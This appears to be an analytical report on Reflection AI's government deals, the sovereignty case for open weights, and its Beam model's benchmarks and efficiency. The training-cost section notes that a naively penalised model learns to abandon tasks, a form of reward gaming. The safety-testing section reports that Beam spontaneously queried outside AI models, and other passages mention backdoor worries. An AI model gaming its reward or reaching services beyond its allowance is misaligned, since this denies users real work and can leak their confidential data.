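The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will provide resources to deploy their systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for networks that carry secret and more sensitive information. The systems are meant to combine data and help commanders understand situations and make decisions. The announcement gives no contract value, duration or minimum purchase, so it does not show whether the department must buy anything from Reflection or has only permitted the company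 to offer its models.

The department described all eight as "leading frontier" AI companies, although Reflection had yet to release a frontier model, while OpenAI and SpaceX already had systems in military use. The official reason for having so many suppliers was to prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one company. An open-weight supplier suits that aim well because the department could keep the model after ending the relationship. But Reflection was not the only such supplier on the list, since Nvidia already had its own open models.

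### The data centre in South Korea

The Korean project is much larger and more concrete. Reflection AI's joint press release with Shinsegae, *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (2026), describes a planned 250-megawatt data centre that would be built in phases and serve Korean companies and public agencies. Reflection is to provide the chips, models and engineering. Shinsegae, a retail conglomerate that was once part of Samsung and owns the E-mart hypermarkets, is responsible for the building, land, power, permits and financing.

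The two companies agreed to form a joint venture by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026). Lee (2026) reported in *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington* that in September they were still working on the venture and looking for a site. On 19 November, *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No, 2026) still described the data centre as a future project. Eight months of preparation isn't unusual for a project of this size, but the companies have little time left to meet their year-end target.

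The deal has no official price. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that it is worth several billion dollars, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *US startup Reflection AI is working with South Korea's Shinsegae Group*.

Laskin says in the release that the Republic of Korea will be able to "control, audit and evolve" the infrastructure. The release says that both governments support the project, but only a Korean retailer and an American startup signed the memorandum. Their joint venture would presumably run the data centre, so a Korean ministry that rented computing there would be the venture's customer. To get the control Laskin describes, the ministry would need its own copy of the weights and somewhere else to run them, or contractual rights over the centre that nobody has yet announced.

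Shinsegae also wants to use AI in its own business to manage stock, speed up deliveries and analyse what shoppers do in its stores and app. These are sensible reasons for a retailer to invest, and they might keep the data centre busy if government demand is slow to arrive, but they have little to do with national sovereignty.

### Whether the Korean project belongs to the US export programme

Several Korean outlets called the project the first partnership under the American AI Exports Program, which grew out of the Action Plan. BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* attributes this description to Shinsegae. The joint press release does not mention the program.

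The claim is hard to accept in any formal sense, because no project could have been a designated export package in March. The companies signed on 16 March, the same day that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) invited American companies to submit proposals. By July the department had 78 applications and had not yet decided which to designate, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It designated the first 33 in November.

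The Korean project might qualify later. Salesforce is in one of the 33 groups (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*), but it is unclear whether Reflection is in any of them. The Commerce Department also planned to take applications for specific overseas deals from 30 November, according to the Chinese newswire 财联社 (*美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). That route seems to suit a project with a known foreign partner. Designation can bring government advocacy, access to federal finance and faster review of export licences.

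For now the documented support is political and includes no commitment of American money. Commerce Secretary Lutnick attended the signing and promised "active support", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Group to Build Korea's Largest AI Data Center*. In September Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the partnership an important milestone in cooperation between the two countries. These endorsements may help Shinsegae find lenders or win over Korean officials.

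### How the disputes with Anthropic affected the pitch

Reflection's case for open weights depends on the risk that someone will cut off access to a closed model or attach conditions to its use. In 2026 the US government's disputes with Anthropic made this risk a practical concern, first for the military and then for customers abroad.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, attributes Anthropic's absence from the May agreements to its dispute with the Pentagon over safety restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) also reports that the new deals followed the collapse of one with Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that Reflection was discussed as an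 alternative federal supplier.

An open-weight model removes this kind of dispute almost entirely. Beam's licence doesn't list forbidden military uses, and Reflection could not see what happened to a copy on a classified network. This is an advantage to officials who think that only the law should limit the armed forces, but a concern to anyone who regards a supplier's conditions as a useful extra check. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, sent by Senator Warren's office in July 2026, challenged the department over the possible misuse of AI and how little it told Congress and the public about its use. Such oversight would matter more with open weights, because the supplier could not refuse uses it objected to.

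Still, the dispute gave Reflection only limited help. OpenAI and Google reached agreements for "lawful operational use" while keeping their best models closed, so the department could solve its problem without open weights. Reflection could hardly have replaced Claude in May because it had not released its model. Being discussed as an alternative probably gave Reflection credibility, but no published contract shows that it took over any of Anthropic's work.

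The June restriction on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models is better evidence for Reflection's pitch to other governments. Foreign customers who had done nothing wrong learned that Washington could suddenly take an American model away from them. Combs (2026) reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that in the same month American officials were promoting a shared commitment on AI among the members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. An ally could reasonably want a model it could keep using without relying on such assurances.

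But the American government made the decision, and Reflection is also an American company. Its pitch depends on foreign ministries concluding that they should own their weights, but they could instead conclude that they should buy from another country.

### Does owning the weights amount to sovereignty?

The best argument that it does starts with a crisis. Suppose a tax authority has built its fraud checks on a closed American model and Washington suspends access. The checks stop that day, and moving to another model means testing everything again. If the authority runs downloaded weights on its own servers, the checks continue. It can take months to choose a replacement, and meanwhile it can hire a local company to fix faults, since the licence doesn't reserve that work for Reflection. Even without a crisis, the authority can negotiate better support because Reflection knows it could leave.

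On this view, countries need protection from sudden coercion, and open weights provide a good deal of it. Complete independence is the wrong standard because hardly any country makes its own advanced chips, and countries buy foreign aircraft and medicines without losing their sovereignty.

The opposing argument is that a ministry could not rely on a frozen copy of Beam for several years. Models age quickly, so the ministry would soon want a newer one, but Reflection might stop publishing weights, fail as a business or face new export rules. The ministry would also need more Nvidia chips as it expanded or its old ones wore out, and those are also subject to American export controls.

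The Korean agreement illustrates this objection. Reflection would supply the chips, models and engineering, which are the hardest parts to replace, while the Korean side would supply land, electricity and money. Korea might acquire a large data centre without learning much about how to train a model. Its auditors could test the finished weights but not inspect the private training data. Korea could "evolve" the system, as Laskin promises, by adapting Beam to Korean law or retail data, but training a successor would require far more expertise and computing power.

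Both arguments are right about different risks. Downloaded weights protect a country well if a supplier or a government decides to switch off a service, and the June episode shows that this risk is real. They protect it much less against slow pressure through chips, support and future versions. How much control a country gains therefore depends heavily on whether it has engineers who can run and retrain the model without Reflection. A government that outsources all of that work may not know how to use the weights if it loses outside support.

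### What Mistral and Chinese developers offer instead

Mistral makes a similar offer and started earlier. Axios reports that Mistral has worked with governments including those of France and Singapore. For a European ministry, Mistral's main advantage is that Washington cannot directly order a French company to withhold its next model. The ministry would still depend on American chips, however. Reflection can offer its ties to Nvidia and the US government, which an ally may value but which worry a buyer trying to reduce its dependence on America.

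Chinese developers offer open weights without requiring a government to sign anything. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as a base for its Southeast Asian language model. A downloaded Chinese model gives the same protection against being switched off as Beam would, and a country can run it on Nvidia chips in its own data centre. The drawbacks are a possible political slant, unresolved worries about backdoors, and dependence on Beijing for later versions. Reflection's claim to offer more sovereignty than Qwen is therefore technically weak. Its stronger argument is that a US ally would rather depend on an American developer than a Chinese one.

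In the United States, Reflection also competes with Meta, which has made its Llama models available to federal agencies through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing body. An agency could have started using open-weight models long before Beam existed.

### Investors with political and security ties

1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, joined Reflection's $2 billion round in October 2025, according to TechCrunch. TechCrunch also lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired a national commission on AI and security, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, as investors in the round. FutureSearch names JPMorgan's Security and Resiliency Initiative, which finances industries the bank considers important to national security, among the reported participants in the March 2026 round.

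The conflict-of-interest concern is that the president's son could profit if his father's administration buys from Reflection, promotes it abroad or writes rules that favour it. Critics have raised this concern mainly about 1789's investments as a whole. The best-known case is Vulcan Elements, a magnet manufacturer that received a $620 million Pentagon loan a few months after 1789 invested. Trump Jr.'s side replied that he had no part in the company's dealings with the government.

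There is no public evidence that he intervened for Reflection either. Intervention isn't needed to explain the agreements, since the company was one of eight military suppliers and one of at least 25 partners in the Genesis Mission. A government looking for American open-weight developers had few to choose from, and Reflection had well-known researchers and Nvidia's backing. But of the suppliers, it had the least to show when it signed. The two departments could settle the question most easily by publishing the terms and their reasons for selecting Reflection, but neither has done so.

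JPMorgan's involvement raises a milder issue. A fund that invests to support national security has good reason to back an American alternative to Chinese models. That isn't improper, but it makes the fund's investment weak evidence of commercial demand.

### Revenue from governments

Reflection has not published any revenue from governments. FutureSearch describes Reflection's federal and Korean deals as "All memoranda, none priced." It is right about the lack of prices, but "all memoranda" is slightly too sweeping, because the War Department calls its deal an agreement and has not disclosed the legal form.

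FutureSearch forecasts that Reflection will have annualised revenue of $60 million from all customers at the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million. Reflection's computing contract with SpaceX costs about $150 million a month, or roughly $5 million a day. A year's revenue at the central forecast would pay for twelve days of computing, and at the top of the range for about two and a half months. FutureSearch gives Mistral's annualised revenue as roughly $312 million two and a half years into its business, so revenue near the top of the range would have a precedent.

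The forecast is one forecaster's judgement, and a single government contract could prove it wrong. The Korean project is the most likely to do so, because it is reportedly worth several billion dollars. But much of that money would go on construction and Nvidia chips, and Shinsegae is responsible for raising it. Reflection's share will depend on the terms of a joint venture that the two companies had not yet announced.

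## Beam compared with Chinese and American open models

A buyer who rules out Chinese models and chooses Beam gets a fast American model under a permissive licence, but gives up a lot of capability. In *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Beam scored 18 in late November 2026. The best Chinese model of about the same size, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 33. Another American model of similar size scored 31, so a buyer could avoid Chinese models and give up only 2 points.

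### What Reflection released

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026, let a small group try it through a waitlist, and published the weights on 16 October. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens at once. Turing Post notes that it handles only text.

Reflection also published most of what a customer needs to run and adapt the model, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). The release includes compressed versions of the weights, which need less memory but lose some quality, along with retraining code and ready-made settings for common server software. A small "drafter" model proposes text for Beam to check, which is faster than having Beam write it all.

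Reflection AI has not released Beam's pretraining data. *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the data came to 23.8 trillion tokens from the public web and commercial sources, including a lot of software code. That description is too general for a buyer with strict rules on provenance. A collection of that size quite possibly contains text that Chinese models wrote, for instance, and outsiders cannot check.

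### Safety testing

According to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, Reflection announced Beam while it was still carrying out its final red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It released the weights eleven days later, with tools for measuring how retraining changes the model's safeguards. Retraining can weaken safeguards by accident, so the tools are useful, but customers have to do the checking themselves.

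No government tester seems to have published an assessment of Beam like CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models. Buyers can look up how GLM-5.2 performed against 31 known hijacking attacks, but they have no equivalent result for Beam. This gap is awkward for Reflection, whose pitch rests on security.

Reflection said that during training, Beam learned on its own to query other AI models when it had web access. A privately hosted agent that does this at work could send confidential material to an outside service, even though the model's weights never leave the customer's building. The customer would need to restrict what the agent can reach online.

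### How capable Beam is

In Reflection's own tests, Beam is about level with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on coding, agent tasks and advanced reasoning. It comes close to Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3.8-Max and trails Moonshot's Kimi K3. But Forlini (2026) points out in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that GLM-5.2 was already out of date, because Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in August.

The clearest of these results is on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Beam completed 80.1 percent of the tasks and Kimi K3 completed 88.3 percent. Reflection also reported that Beam scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, against 77.6 percent for Inkling, an American rival from Thinking Machines Lab. That lead means little because the problems have been public since 2024, so recent models may have seen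 some of them in training.

Artificial Analysis' results are much less favorable to Beam. According to FutureSearch's *reflection ai forecast*, Beam first scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, tenth among open-weight models, while the leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46. Artificial Analysis has since switched to harder tests, which lowered Beam's score to 18 and MiMo's to 30. Relative to MiMo, Beam fell only slightly, from 65 percent of MiMo's score to 60 percent.

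These are some of the models in the November table:

| Model | Developer's country | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2,800 | 104 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 552 | 16 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 753 | 40 | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 594 | 17 | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 1,100 | 52 | 26 |
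| Qwen3.8 27B | China | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | United States | 501 | 23 | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | United States | 120 | 12 | 14 |

The comparison with Qwen3.8 27B is probably the most damaging for Beam. Alibaba's model has about a twentieth as many parameters, so it fits on far cheaper hardware, and it still scored slightly higher.

Part of the difference between Reflection's results and the index comes from what each measures. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to four areas: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Its tests include office tasks, repairs to open-source software, physics problems and questions that catch models inventing facts. Reflection built Beam mainly for coding and agents, which make up only part of the index. Some tests include images for models that can read them, which may put a text-only model at a disadvantage. The overall score therefore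 matters less to a company that wants help with code than to a ministry that wants a general assistant. Even so, half the index covers coding and knowledge work, and if Beam really matched GLM-5.2, it would be unlikely to finish so far behind that model's successor.

### How Reflection trained Beam to use fewer tokens

Reflection's main argument for Beam is its running cost. During reinforcement learning, it rewarded the model for finishing tasks and penalised it for using unnecessary tokens. A simple version of such a reward is

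r = s − λT,

where s is 1 if the model finishes the task and 0 if it fails, T is the number of tokens it used, and λ sets how heavily tokens count. If the model succeeds with probability p, a serious attempt earns p − λT on average, while giving up at once earns roughly zero. On hard tasks p is small early in training, so giving up pays better whenever p is less than λT.

Antonoglou described this problem to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. He said that a model developers penalise "naively" "will just learn to not solve the task". His remedy was extensive practice, which raises p until a serious attempt is worth its tokens. Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. Pretraining took slightly less time on 6,144 of the same chips, so the practice stage used well over half the computing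 in these two runs.

Antonoglou also said that shortening Beam's answers did not make it worse in any other way. This is hard for outsiders to judge. If the penalty had reduced Beam's ability, one would expect a quick model with modest scores, but a new lab's first large model might have modest scores anyway. To find out, Reflection would have to compare Beam with a version trained without the penalty.

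### Whether Beam is three to four times cheaper to run

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Marshall compares two imaginary models. One charges $1 per million tokens and needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, which costs 3 cents. The other charges $2 per million but needs only 10,000 tokens, so the same fix costs 2 cents.

The example assumes that both models fix the bug. If a customer repeats failed attempts at the same cost each time, the average cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If the first model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, both cost about 3.3 cents per finished task, and the second saves nothing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Beam succeeds about nine-tenths as often as Kimi K3, so a small saving per attempt would make up for its lower success rate. On harder work, Beam would have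 to be much cheaper. A model that fails once at a hard task will also often fail again.

Reflection claims that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with three to four times less computing. It called this an approximate comparison, not a measurement. Forlini instead reports that Reflection claimed the same advantage over other Western open models, not over GLM-5.2.

Reflection estimates the computing per token from a model's active parameters. GLM-5.2 is about the same size as GLM-5.3, so it probably also has about 40 billion active parameters. If so, each of its tokens takes about 1.7 times (40/23) as much computing as one of Beam's. To use three to four times as much computing as Beam in total, GLM-5.2 would also have to use about 1.7 to 2.3 times as many tokens, which is plausible because Beam was trained to be brief.

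The estimate leaves out much of what a customer pays for. A server has to hold all 501 billion parameters in memory, though it uses few of them for each token. Hugging Face's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-BF16* lists a minimum of eight Nvidia H200 chips for a model slightly larger than Beam. The cost of handling long documents also depends on more than active parameters, and hosting companies set their own prices. When Reflection released the weights, it had not yet set a price for its own service, which was free during a public beta.

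A bigger weakness is that Reflection's chart of scores against tokens omits DeepSeek, which Marshall describes as the Chinese lab with the strongest reputation for efficiency. The chart covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Glimmer. Antonoglou said that Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But by Reflection's own method, each V4.1 Flash token takes about 30 percent less computing than a Beam token, so Beam uses less computing overall only if it needs less than about 70 percent as many tokens.

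Independent testing supports the general claim that Beam is efficient. Artificial Analysis said early signs suggested that Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models "for its level of intelligence", an important qualification given its score. In its *Comparison of Models*, which includes closed models, Beam has the third-lowest time per task, behind two OpenAI models on low-effort settings. Time also depends on the hosting company's hardware, so this result doesn't confirm the figure of three to four. Still, for a company with a lot of fairly easy coding work, Beam's speed could matter more than its place in the ranking.

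### Other American open models

The American model that scored 31 is Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. It has fewer active parameters than Beam and scores only two points below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so buyers of models this size can now avoid Chinese developers without giving up much capability. The gap is still large at the top of the table, where Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the best American model listed by 15 points, although it has more than four times as many active parameters as Beam and is correspondingly expensive to run.

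Thinking Machines trained the first version of Inkling, released in July 2026, partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This is unlikely to bother most companies, but a defence ministry worried about hidden slants or backdoors would want to know whether Inkling 2 Small was trained on similar data, and should ask Reflection the same question about Beam.

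Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, the day before Beam's weights came out, and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, so each token takes about 1.8 times as much computation as one of Beam's. Neither model matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to each company's published scores.

Beam has a better licence than Meta's model. Meta requires products built on its model to display "Built with Muse Spark Open", and any company with more than $20 million in revenue must reach a separate agreement before selling access to the model as a service. The House committees complained about similar terms in Chinese licences. Beam's Apache 2.0 licence has no such conditions, which matters most to cloud companies and to software firms that resell a model inside their own products.

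Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, more than twice Beam's number. Hugging Face lists it under Nvidia's own open model licence. Nemotron's main advantage over Beam is its published training data, which is useful to researchers and anyone who wants to check where the data came from.

Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it also presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. Reflection makes a similar pitch but has far fewer customers.

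### Whether the gap still existed

In 2025 Antonoglou complained that the West had no powerful open base model. That was no longer true by the time Reflection announced Beam, and Reflection's own chart included models from three American rivals. But no American open model matched the best Chinese ones, and Beam did not change that. Deutscher's claim that Beam is the first open model from an American startup to match or beat leading Chinese ones holds only on Reflection's scores.

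Beam is a useful addition to the American open models because it combines low running costs with a licence that lets anyone resell it. But it falls well short of the world-leading open model that Antonoglou had hoped to release in 2026.

Reflection may do better with its next model. The Information reported that Reflection planned a larger version for early 2027. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11 percent chance of leading Artificial Analysis' open-weight ranking at any point before 2028. It thinks new labs almost never reach the top with a first model, but the lead has been changing every month or two.

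### Use since release

There seem to be no public figures on Beam's usage. Just before the launch, Forlini looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The most used open models there came from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, Tencent and Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron was the most popular American open model, in sixth place, and the next was OpenAI's gpt-oss, in 19th.

The number of companies that host a model is a rough measure of demand. In November, Artificial Analysis listed five hosts for Beam, 27 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 29 for GLM-5.3. Beam had been available for only about five weeks, and Inkling 2 Small, which scores much higher, had four hosts, so Beam's low count may be due more to its recent release than to a lack of appeal. The count also excludes customers who run Beam on their own machines, as Reflection hopes governments and large companies will.
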